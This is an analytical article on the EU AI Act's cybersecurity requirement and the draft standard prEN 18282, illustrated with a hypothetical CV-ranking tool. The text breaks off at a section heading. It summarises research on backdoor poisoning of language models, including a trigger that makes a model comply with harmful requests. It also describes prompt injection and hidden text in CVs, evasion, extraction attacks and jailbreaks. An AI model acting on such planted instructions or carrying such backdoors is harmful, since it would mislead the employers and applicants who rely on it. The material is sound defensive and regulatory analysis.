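# How the draft standard prEN 18282 implements the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the EU AI Act

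## What Article 15 requires and where the draft standard stands

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, places few or no obligations on most systems, and puts its heaviest duties on the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 sets three of those duties, covering accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but contains no thresholds, test methods or lists of controls. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18282, meant to supply these for the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European Standard.

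### High-risk systems and their providers

Under the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment.

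Both routes have exceptions. The provider of a system in an Annex III area may conclude that the system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before putting it on the market. This exception is not available for systems that profile individuals. On the product side, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed what counts as a safety component. Software that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where Article 15 does not apply directly and the sector's own law has to include matching requirements.

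The duty to meet Article 15 falls on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. An employer or bank that only uses the system is a deployer. A firm that builds its product on someone else's model is still the provider of that product, so it is responsible for a tampered component even if it did not train that component. The Act therefore requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This requirement does not apply to free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

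### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity reach an "appropriate" level and stay consistent throughout the lifecycle. It gives no figure for that level. Under Article 8, the level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which ordered the standard, describes the state of the art as technical capability that the field accepts as good practice, which need not include research still at the experimental stage. A provider of exam-scoring software thus has no obvious duty to adopt a defence known only from a recent paper, but it probably cannot rely for years on the defences it had at launch, because the duty runs for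 the whole lifecycle.

Paragraph 2 imposes a duty only on the Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, working with bodies such as metrology authorities. The paragraph does not mention cybersecurity by name, but its reference to other performance metrics could cover it.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The European Commission describes accuracy broadly in its request, as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and treats "statistical accuracy" as only one possible metric. Article 13, on information for deployers, requires the instructions to also give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

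Paragraph 4 covers robustness, meaning resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must also eliminate feedback loops, or reduce them as far as possible, and mitigate any that remain. In a feedback loop, biased outputs shape the system's later inputs. For example, a credit model retrained only on loans it approved gets no data on rejected applicants who would have repaid.

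Paragraph 5 adds an adversary. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks, so the law expects less of a low-stakes tool on a closed network than of one that takes files from strangers. For AI-specific vulnerabilities the paragraph goes further and requires, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five things:

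- data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data a system learns from, for instance by planting mislabelled records in the training set;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component before the provider builds on it;
- model evasion, which works through adversarial examples, inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions;
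- model flaws, weaknesses in a model's design, configuration or implementation that an attacker can exploit.

The fifth item doesn't fit well with the others, because a flaw is something an attack uses rather than an attack itself, and it is unclear what it means to "respond to" one. Because the measures are required only "where appropriate", the provider must decide which ones its system needs and defend that decision later.

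This wording is still in force. The Digital Omnibus made 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act, including changes to Articles 10, 11 and 17, but left Article 15 unchanged. It added Article 42(3), which repeats a link between Article 15 and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software products. It also added Article 2(13), which allows the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to AI in regulated products where the product law already gives equal or better protection, and requires it to adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. Part of Article 15 could then stop applying to some products. Article 2(13) does not cover systems that are high-risk only because of Annex III.

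### Why a standard supplies the detail

A harmonised standard is a voluntary European standard that a standards organisation writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It has legal effect only once the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, systems developed in accordance with the standard enjoy a legal presumption of conformity, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* by the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

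In EU product law, legislators have long set the essential requirements and left engineers to specify how to meet them. This division suits Article 15(5) because the paragraph covers both a surgical robot and a program that marks school essays, and no list of controls in a statute would fit both. Attack and defence techniques also change faster than the EU can amend a regulation, whereas a standards committee can revise its text without a vote in Parliament. In its request, the European Commission also argues that performance-based, technology-neutral standards put suppliers, especially small ones, on an equal footing.

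A drawback of this arrangement is that much of the law's practical content ends up in documents that private associations write and sell. The German standards body DIN charges from €149.80 for prEN 18282, and the free preview stops partway through the definitions. The Court of Justice of the EU held in March 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure of harmonised standards, and the Commission acknowledges in its request that people may seek access to the AI standards on that basis. However, prEN 18282 is not yet a harmonised standard because it is still a draft at the enquiry stage.

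### The Commission's request

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, in request M/593, while the Act was still a proposal. The deadline was April 2025, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025). CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays by September 2024, and they missed the deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a revised one, M/613, to match the final text of the Act. CEN and CENELEC also missed the new deadline of 31 August 2025.

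M/613 covers ten areas, with separate entries for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it requires specifications that fully cover Article 15(5) and take due account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. The general conditions that apply to every standard on the list are more demanding. Where applicable, a standard must contain testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria, so that an assessor can tell whether a provider has met it. An annex must show which clauses correspond to which legal requirements and identify any gaps. If a standard works only in combination with another, it must state this and must not present the other's coverage as its own.

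The cybersecurity instruction used to be broader. The proposal that launched the project, reproduced in BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, quotes a May 2022 draft of the first request. That draft called for measures against attacks on both AI-specific assets and the underlying ICT infrastructure. M/613 simply refers to Article 15(5), and the standard's drafters have since left conventional cybersecurity out of its scope.

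### From working draft to enquiry

Working Group 5 of Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), the AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is responsible for drafting the standard. The project entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* gives the start date as 2 October 2024, more than sixteen months after the first request and about six months before that request's deadline.

After both deadlines had passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package in mid-October 2025, meant to have the AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement does not name. The boards also shortened the approval procedure. Normally, national standards bodies collect comments and vote on a draft at the enquiry stage, and the committee then works through the comments before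 a second, formal vote. Under the October decision, if the enquiry vote is positive, the committee can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version of the standard.

The Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and found that it needed a series of improvements before it could qualify as a harmonised standard. In December, the committee's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (European Trade Union Confederation, 2025) reported that the drafters were rewriting the text comprehensively and hoped to have a new version before Christmas. At the committee's November plenary, Commission representatives had attributed the delays across the programme mainly to a shortage of technical expertise.

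The rewritten draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*). Its scope repeats the five-item list in Article 15(5) almost word for word. National comment periods ended in July, on the 9th in Finland (SFS, *prEN 18282*, 2026), the 14th in Lithuania (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026, posted by the Lithuanian national body) and the 15th in Germany (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

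No result of the enquiry appears to be public as of early December 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only the programme's quality management standard had been published by October, and the rest were still in development. An undated list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also includes prEN 18282 among the unfinished projects. The catalogue forecast publication on 12 January 2027, but that forecast was made around the start of the enquiry, so it is little evidence of how the vote went.

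National members do not always approve a draft at enquiry. The quality-management draft, prEN 18286, failed in January 2026 on both the number of members in favour and the count weighted by population, and it drew 1,288 comments, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported. It was published that October, about nine months after its enquiry closed. A similar delay for prEN 18282 would put publication in spring 2027, after the Commission's request expires on 28 February. If the members approved prEN 18282 and the committee skips the formal vote, the first edition should stay close to the text of May 2026. A negative vote would mean another round of changes.

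### When the rules apply

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates, so Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk under Annex I. The reasons in its recitals include the late arrival of standards, missing guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities.

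According to the Official Journal, which is authoritative, Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, the Council adopted its decision on 29 June, and the act is dated 8 July. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's timeline instead lists 29 May as the date Parliament and the Council adopted it.

According to ETUC, the Commission first proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support tools. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead, so providers will have to meet Article 15(5) from December 2027 even if prEN 18282 is unfinished. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are further units of the same type and model. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August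 2030.

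## How the draft's clauses answer Article 15(5): the case of a recruitment tool

In this hypothetical example, a software company builds a recruitment tool by fine-tuning (further training) another firm's language model on 50,000 past hiring decisions from its client employers. When an employer has a vacancy, the tool reads the applications, retrieves relevant company documents such as job descriptions, and gives the recruiter a ranked list of applicants. The company sells the tool under its own name, so it is the provider.

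The tool is high-risk under Annex III because it is recruitment software, which can affect people's career prospects and livelihoods (Recital 57 of the AI Act). The exception for Annex III systems without significant risk does not apply, since scoring people on their suitability for a job is a form of profiling.

The draft's requirements are in clauses 5 to 12. Clause 5 sets out a general framework, and the provider then works through circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and documentation. Only the clause headings are free to read, in CEN-CENELEC's published contents list, so the descriptions of the clauses here are inferences from those headings, with help from the draft's introduction and definitions. The measures suggested below for the recruitment tool are illustrations, not text from the draft.

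### From circumstances to risks

Clause 6 deals with the circumstances mentioned in Article 15(5), and clause 9 with the risks.

Under clause 6, the provider describes the tool's context, assets and operating conditions. CEN-CENELEC defines the environment as long-term structural factors, and circumstances as short-term conditions that enable or shape a risk. The tool's environment includes a careers website where anyone can upload a file. A graduate recruitment round is a circumstance, because applications increase and recruiters have less time to look past the top of the list. Annex D, which covers AI-specific assets, is normative, meaning that it is part of the requirements, while Annexes A to C only give guidance. The tool's assets would probably include the fine-tuned model, the hiring records, the employers' documents and the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions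 to the model.

Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities and clause 8 covers threats. One vulnerability is that the tool's model receives the provider's instructions and the applicant's CV as a single stream of text and may confuse the two. The matching threat is an applicant who hides text in a CV to rank higher. Each clause ends with a sub-clause on linking its list to the other clause's list and to the measures, so an assessor should be able to trace any measure back to the vulnerability it addresses.

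Under clause 9, the provider determines which risks are relevant and feeds them into the risk management system that Article 9 of the Act requires. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), describes that system and requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify any acceptable level. The tool's provider would therefore decide how often a manipulated CV may reach the shortlist.

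The two drafts define risk differently. The cybersecurity draft adapts a definition from the Cyber Resilience Act, "potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident", and adds a note about harm to an organisation. The risk management draft covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is not meant for risks that organisations face. If one applicant's hidden text pushes a better-qualified applicant off the shortlist, the better-qualified applicant loses a chance at a job, though the employer may lose little. A provider that counted only the organisation's loss would rate this risk too low. The cybersecurity draft could correct for this in clause 9.3, whose heading mentions a link to the system's wider risk controls. But the draft has no normative references, so a provider can follow it without applying the risk management standard.

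### Five attacks and five kinds of measure

Clause 10 copies the structure of Article 15(5). It has a sub-clause for each of the five attacks the law lists, and divides each sub-clause into measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. A sixth sub-clause covers generative AI. The tests in clause 11 seem to follow the same order, but every pairing in this table is inferred from headings.

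| Attack | Measures | Matching test clause (inferred) | How close the headings are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10.1 | 11.4 Poisoning resistance testing | Both name poisoning |
| Model poisoning | 10.2 | 11.4 Poisoning resistance testing | Both name poisoning, but 11.4 does not specify data or model |
| Model evasion | 10.3 | 11.5 Adversarial testing | Both use "adversarial" |
| Confidentiality attacks | 10.4 | 11.6 Confidentiality testing | Both name confidentiality |
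| Model flaws | 10.5 | 11.7 Model or algorithm exploitation testing | Similar subject, different terms |
| Threats related to generative AI | 10.6 | Perhaps 11.8 Composite and red-team testing | No test heading names generative AI |

The numbering of the smaller sub-clauses differs between editions, so citations to them should name the edition. Prevention is 10.3.2 in the version that the Slovenian standards body circulated, where 10.3 opens with a "General" sub-clause, whereas it is 10.3.1 in the German edition of the CEN-CENELEC draft.

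The free preview defines two of the five kinds of measure. Detecting means identifying an attack or attempted attack during training, deployment or operation. Controlling means limiting, containing or managing the consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. This second definition is useful because the Act does not explain what it means to "control for" an attack, and a provider could have read the phrase as another word for prevention.

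### Data poisoning, from prevention to control

For the recruitment tool, prevention (10.1.1) would start with limiting who can add to the training data. The provider could accept hiring records only from named staff at each employer, note where every record came from, and filter out suspicious ones before training. It would also have to limit who can edit the documents the tool retrieves.

A large dataset offers little protection against poisoning by itself. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish only when the input contained a trigger phrase. 250 documents were enough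 for the backdoor to work at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

The same researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to the recruitment tool's situation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The tool's provider therefore should not count on its 50,000 records to dilute a few bad ones. But Souly and colleagues did not test a ranking task, and they assumed an attacker who can change training examples at will. An outside applicant would control only the CV in a training record, because the employer decides whom to hire.

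For detection (10.1.2), the provider could rank a fixed set of test applications after every round of training and look for unexplained changes. This would catch poisoning that distorts the rankings in general, but it would probably miss a backdoor, because the poisoned models in the study behaved normally without the trigger. The provider would also have to search for hidden triggers. Souly and colleagues call for more research on this type of defence.

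If the provider finds poisoned records, it could respond (10.1.3) by suspending automatic ranking for the affected vacancies, warning the employers and asking recruiters to read the applications themselves. Resolving the attack (10.1.4) presumably means removing its cause. If the poison is in a retrieved document, deleting the document may be enough. Poisoned hiring records are harder to deal with because they have already changed the model, so the provider would have to go back to a clean version and retrain. Training the affected model further on clean data is less reliable. In a separate experiment, this only slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

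As a control (10.1.5), the provider could train a separate model for each employer, so that one employer's poisoned records cannot affect another's rankings. Each model would then have less training data, which might make its rankings worse.

### The other four attacks

Model poisoning could reach the tool through the language model the provider bought. The provider can check that the file it received is identical to the one the supplier released. This check reveals tampering in transit, but not a backdoor the supplier unknowingly picked up from poisoned web pages. Such a backdoor would be data poisoning for the supplier and a poisoned component for the provider. It is unclear how often it would survive the supplier's later safety training; Souly and colleagues did not test this.

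The obvious evasion attack is to add text to a CV so that the software extracts it but a human reader does not see it. To detect this, the provider can compare the extracted text with an image of each page and flag any text that is missing from the image.

In a confidentiality attack, someone could query the tool repeatedly to find out whether a particular person's application was among the training records. The provider could make this harder by removing names and contact details from the records before fine-tuning.

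If the tool inserts the CV into the prompt with nothing to separate it from the provider's instructions, that is a model flaw, and redesigning the prompt would resolve it. The draft's definition of a model flaw is not entirely consistent, because it describes a weakness "that is exploited" while a note adds that flaws exist independently of external attacks. It is also unclear where this flaw belongs in the provider's files, since it also makes the hidden-text attack possible. The links between clauses 7, 8 and 10 would have to prevent the provider from treating the same problem twice, or from leaving it out of each clause's files because it seems to fall under another clause.

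### Where the draft goes beyond the law's wording

The draft's definition of data poisoning covers training data, as Article 15(5) does, and also data used "during inference or retrieval processes". This addition is important for the recruitment tool because someone who alters a job description in the employer's files can change the ranking without touching the training data. On the law's wording alone, it would be unclear whether that counts as data poisoning.

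The draft also defines prompt injection, which the Act does not mention. The attacker puts instructions for the system either in the input itself (direct prompt injection) or in material that the system processes later, such as a web page or a CV (indirect prompt injection). Both additions seem compatible with the law, because Article 15(5) lists what the technical solutions must "include" and does not present the list as complete. In its request for the standard, the European Commission ruled out only definitions that contradict the Act or its intent.

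Even so, the new definition misses most of the hidden text that applicants put in their CVs. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden injected text. That share peaked in 2024 and then fell slightly, although the number of such CVs kept growing with the volume of applications. More than 90% of the injections contained no explicit instructions, only added material such as lists of skills or invented experience. The researchers call this prompt injection too, but the draft's definition requires instructions. A provider following the draft would have to treat hidden skills as model evasion, which the draft defines more broadly as altering a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs.

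The 1% figure counts attempts, not successful manipulations. It could also be too low, because the detectors may miss some cases. The researchers report high precision, which means few false alarms but does not measure missed cases. HireEZ employs one of the authors and uses the detectors in its own products.

Language models are the main target of prompt injection, yet the draft's clause on generative AI, clause 10.6, is short and has no sub-clauses for the five kinds of measure. It starts on page 35 of the Slovenian version and clause 11 starts on page 36. In the German edition, both start on the same page. By comparison, data poisoning gets about two pages. The provider of a language-model tool will therefore have to rely mostly on the general clauses, which also have to work for image recognition and credit scoring.

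### Testing and documentation

Clause 11 begins with general requirements and "life cycle triggers", presumably events after which the provider has to test again. For the tool, these could include further fine-tuning, a new version of the underlying model or a change in how it reads files. Clause 11.5.4 covers assumptions about what the attacker knows. An applicant usually knows that employers use automated screening but cannot see the prompt or the model. A test that assumes only this knowledge is realistic for a single applicant, but too lenient if people share successful tricks online.

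Published research gives the provider good reason to test defences rather than simply install a product. Zhang and colleagues found that general-purpose detectors of prompt injection had limited success on CVs, because a CV is long and the injected passage is easily lost in it. The detectors they built for CVs did better. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), another study of CV screening, describes current defences as "largely ineffective" on the basis of preliminary results. *ResumeShield* (2026) combines four defences that work without access to the model's internals, and provides an open benchmark with nine ways of concealing text. The benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the defence, and counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome. That is the right measure for a recruitment tool, because a hidden passage does no harm if it doesn't affect the model's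 output.

The headings of clause 12 repeat the earlier steps. The provider documents circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and the instructions for use (12.7). Employers control part of the tool's security, so they would need the instructions to cover who should be able to edit the retrieved documents, which file types the provider has tested, and what to do when the tool flags a CV. For more detail on measures, the provider can consult the *Cybersecurity guideline*, a free guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. It has sections of "applicable measures" on topics such as resistance to alterations of use.

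The draft gives less weight to organisational controls. Its scope includes both organisational and technical solutions, and some measures in clause 10 may well be organisational. But the annex on organisational controls, which covers management systems and good software engineering, contains only recommendations.

### How objective the criteria can be

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal. This sentence is older than the current requirements. It appears word for word in the original project proposal on BSI's website and was kept in the rewrite of late 2025.

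The draft's introduction sets out four principles for applying it. Under Principle 1, the draft applies to high-risk systems, though others can use it too. Under Principle 2, it complements conventional cybersecurity and does not replace duties such as data governance or human oversight. Principle 3 lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as it can justify them in the technical documentation. Under Principle 4, mitigation is meant to be proportionate and evidence-based, and the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

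Principle 4 is compatible with objective criteria. A car can pass a crash test without protecting its passengers in every crash. Principle 3 is harder to reconcile with such criteria. Suppose the tool's provider decides that it lacks the means to search for backdoors and screens the hiring records instead. An assessor can easily check that the documentation contains a justification, but to judge whether it is good enough, the assessor needs to know what the screening has to achieve.

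The headings suggest that the draft's criteria are in "Required outcomes" (5.3) and "Acceptance criteria" (11.9), though they could also be spread through clause 10. In the Slovenian version, 11.9 shares a page with two other sub-clauses and the start of clause 12, which leaves enough space for a rule on how providers set their own pass marks but hardly enough for pass marks that cover every attack on every type of high-risk system.

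There are good reasons to leave providers this freedom. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that general yet useful criteria are "inherently difficult" to derive for such varied systems. It deals with accuracy and transparency, but the difficulty is at least as great in security, where attackers adapt. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting requirements, including those on cybersecurity, to the severity and uncertainty of the risk, which a single threshold cannot do. The European Commission accepted some of this in its request, acknowledging that standards cannot always consider each intended purpose and requiring at least a range of technical options for providers to assess. It set specific requirements on sector-specific specifications for accuracy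 and human oversight, but none for cybersecurity.

The argument against flexible criteria is that they may settle very little. Two companies could sell nearly identical recruitment tools, one accepting that 1% of manipulated CVs reach the shortlist and the other accepting 20%. Both could document their reasons and claim to follow the standard, and applicants could not tell the tools apart. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues for robustness standards that are more sensitive to context. It also reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a few requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary.

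The case against the draft is stronger on measurement than on thresholds. A standard could require every provider of a CV-ranking tool to measure and disclose how often an adaptive attacker changes the outcome, while leaving the acceptable rate to the provider's risk assessment. The *ResumeShield* benchmark suggests that such a test is practical for recruitment. An assessor could then compare the two companies' figures and ask the second to justify its 20%.

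## Where cybersecurity ends and accuracy, robustness and ordinary IT security begin

Many things besides an attack on the model can push a well-qualified applicant off the recruitment tool's shortlist. Compare four failures:

- An applicant uploads a blurred scan of a printed CV, and the tool reads eleven years of experience as one.
- An applicant hides an instruction in a CV that tells the model to rank it first.
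- The tool keeps learning from recruiters' decisions. Recruiters mostly interview the people at the top of its list, so it learns that its own rankings were right.
- An intruder logs in with a recruiter's stolen password and changes the stored scores.

| Failure | Paragraph of Article 15 | Does prEN 18282 cover it? | Other standards and laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan | 15(4), and 15(1) and (3) if such scans are common | No | Planned standards on robustness and accuracy |
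| Hidden instruction | 15(5) | Yes, as indirect prompt injection | Risk management under Article 9 |
| Learning from its own rankings | 15(4) | Only if someone poisons the data on purpose | Planned robustness standard; draft on bias, prEN 18283 |
| Stolen password | 15(5) | No, unless the intruder tampers with the model or its data | Data protection law; for some companies or products, NIS2 or the Cyber Resilience Act |

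The blurred scan could be an accuracy problem as well as a robustness problem, depending on how common such images are. If one applicant in a thousand sends a bad scan, the provider can treat it as a disturbance that the tool should withstand. If a fifth of applicants photograph their CVs with a phone, these images are normal input, and the accuracy figure in the instructions for use should reflect them. Annex IV of the Act also requires the provider to document accuracy for specific groups as well as overall, which would matter if most applicants who send photographs don't have a computer.

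### Accident or intent

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) argues that paragraphs 4 and 5 both aim at consistent performance, but that paragraph 4 deals with unintentional causes of inconsistency and paragraph 5 with deliberate ones. The blurred scan and the self-confirming rankings are therefore robustness problems, and the hidden instruction and the stolen password are cybersecurity problems.

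Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" both for coping with shifted or noisy data (non-adversarial robustness) and for withstanding deliberately manipulated inputs (adversarial robustness). As a rule of thumb, Nolte and colleagues match the non-adversarial kind to paragraph 4 of Article 15 and the adversarial kind to paragraph 5. A provider who reads a paper on "robust" CV ranking should check which kind the researchers tested before citing it as evidence for either paragraph.

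EU documents used to follow the researchers' usage. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and the Commission's 2020 White Paper put it under robustness and accuracy. The 2021 proposal for the Act was the first official document to put it under cybersecurity. Recital 27 of the final Act still puts resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance under technical robustness, apparently as a leftover from the earlier documents.

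Some papers still group robustness and cybersecurity together. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts adversarial attacks, data drift and component malfunctions under a single robustness requirement. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) refers readers to Nolte and colleagues for legal analysis, but uses "robustness" for a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to subvert its safeguards. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), however, has separate questions on the thresholds for robustness and for cybersecurity. Keeping them separate is safer for a provider because different standards will cover them.

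More seriously, the split conflicts with older EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect network and information systems, their users and other affected people from cyberthreats, which include accidents. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. Nolte and colleagues therefore see a conflict between the narrow requirement in Article 15 and a certificate based on a broad definition.

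prEN 18282 has a similar inconsistency. CEN-CENELEC defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against malicious third parties, but defines a cybersecurity incident as any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets. If a technician accidentally deletes half of the hiring records, that is an incident under the draft, even though no attacker was involved.

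The classification could also affect how much the provider has to do. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 only requires them to be resilient, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty is slightly stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. This explanation fits software bugs better than it fits the recruitment tool, whose provider has no more control over the quality of applicants' scans than over hidden text.

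Paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures, such as procedures and staff training, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The draft's scope includes organisational solutions, so in this respect it is broader than paragraph 5, which it implements.

### Where the distinction breaks down

Researchers usually measure robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on clean data with its accuracy on altered data. Suppose the tool makes the right shortlisting decision for 90% of test applications. Accuracy falls to 80% when the provider blurs the scans, and also falls to 80% when it adds hidden text to the original scans instead. The provider knows which paragraph of Article 15 each test result belongs to because it made the changes. When accuracy falls in live use, the provider has to investigate before it can tell an accident from an attack, so the monitoring that reveals the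 drop has to serve both paragraphs.

The choice of metric affects the result too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and the tool classifies everyone correctly on clean scans. Blurred scans then make it miss 25 of the suitable applicants. The share of correct decisions falls only to 97.5%, but the share of suitable applicants it finds falls to 50%. A provider that reported only the first metric could describe the tool as robust. Nolte and colleagues warn of such "robustness hacking" and call for standards to guide the choice of metric.

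Adversarial training serves both paragraphs. The provider adds manipulated examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. For the recruitment tool, these could be CVs with hidden text, paired with the scores they would deserve without it. This might teach the model to ignore manipulation, and perhaps also to handle stray text that scanning software inserts by accident. The training may make the tool less accurate on ordinary CVs, although researchers disagree about whether robustness and accuracy conflict. The provider would have to test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity afterwards, even if it used adversarial training only for paragraph 5.

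An attacker can exploit a feedback loop that began by accident. Article 15(4) applies when a hiring tool learns from the decisions of recruiters who followed its rankings in good faith. If a staffing agency reports hires that never happened so that the tool will favour its candidates, that is data poisoning under Article 15(5). The two problems need different remedies. Showing recruiters a random selection of low-ranked applicants would give the tool data on people it would otherwise never learn from, but it would not stop the agency. Checking reported hires against payroll records would catch the agency's false reports, but the accidental loop would continue because the hires behind it are real.

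Paragraph 4's rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models may still have to deal with such loops under paragraph 1, because the loops can reduce accuracy as the population changes. A tool that the provider retrains every three months on recruiters' decisions does not learn continuously, but it affects applicants in much the same way as one that does, so its provider would be wise to treat paragraph 4 as applicable.

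### Who counts as an attacker

Article 15(5) protects against "unauthorised third parties". The introduction to prEN 18282 uses the same phrase, but the standard's formal definition of cybersecurity for AI systems follows Recital 76, which refers to "malicious third parties". The two phrases are easy to confuse, and Nolte and colleagues at one point attribute the recital's wording to Article 15(5).

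The applicant who hides an instruction in her CV is a third party, since she works for neither the provider nor the employer. She has permission to upload a CV to the careers website, but not to instruct the model, so whether she is unauthorised depends on which of these acts is assessed. It makes more sense to assess the instruction, because CEN-CENELEC defines an attack to include unauthorised use of an asset, and Article 15(5) explicitly covers inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which people can often submit through ordinary channels.

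It is less clear that she is malicious, since she wants a job and may believe that she is only correcting for an unfair filter. If "malicious" means intending to harm someone, the definition excludes her and many of the people most likely to manipulate this tool. If it means intending to manipulate the system, the definition covers her. The draft's definition of indirect prompt injection supports the second meaning, because it requires an aim contrary to the system's intended use but no ill will. Even that meaning would not cover an applicant who unknowingly downloads a CV template with hidden text, where the attacker is whoever put the text in the template.

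Suppose a recruiter with a valid account helps a friend rise in the ranking by adding the friend's unusual qualification to the job description. She is acting deliberately and without her employer's permission, so she would probably be both unauthorised and malicious. It is less clear whether she is a third party, a term the AI Act does not define. EU data protection law excludes from its definition people who are authorised to process data under an organisation's direct authority, and by analogy a recruiter using her own account might not be a third party. But one could argue that she becomes one when she uses the tool for her own ends.

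Commentators generally count users among the possible attackers. *Regulating AI Agents* refers to "users or third parties". Nolte and colleagues classify jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter, and the person who gets a language model to bypass its safety constraints is often the user. The draft's definition of direct prompt injection also has no exception for authorised users. A provider should therefore plan for dishonest recruiters. It would have to do so even on a narrow reading of Article 15(5), because Article 9 requires it to assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

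CEN-CENELEC could remove part of the uncertainty by replacing "malicious", the recital's word, with "unauthorised", the article's word, in the definition. Only the article is binding, although the Court of Justice often relies on recitals to interpret the law. The change would settle the applicant's case, but the recruiter's would still depend on what "third party" means.

### The standards for accuracy and robustness

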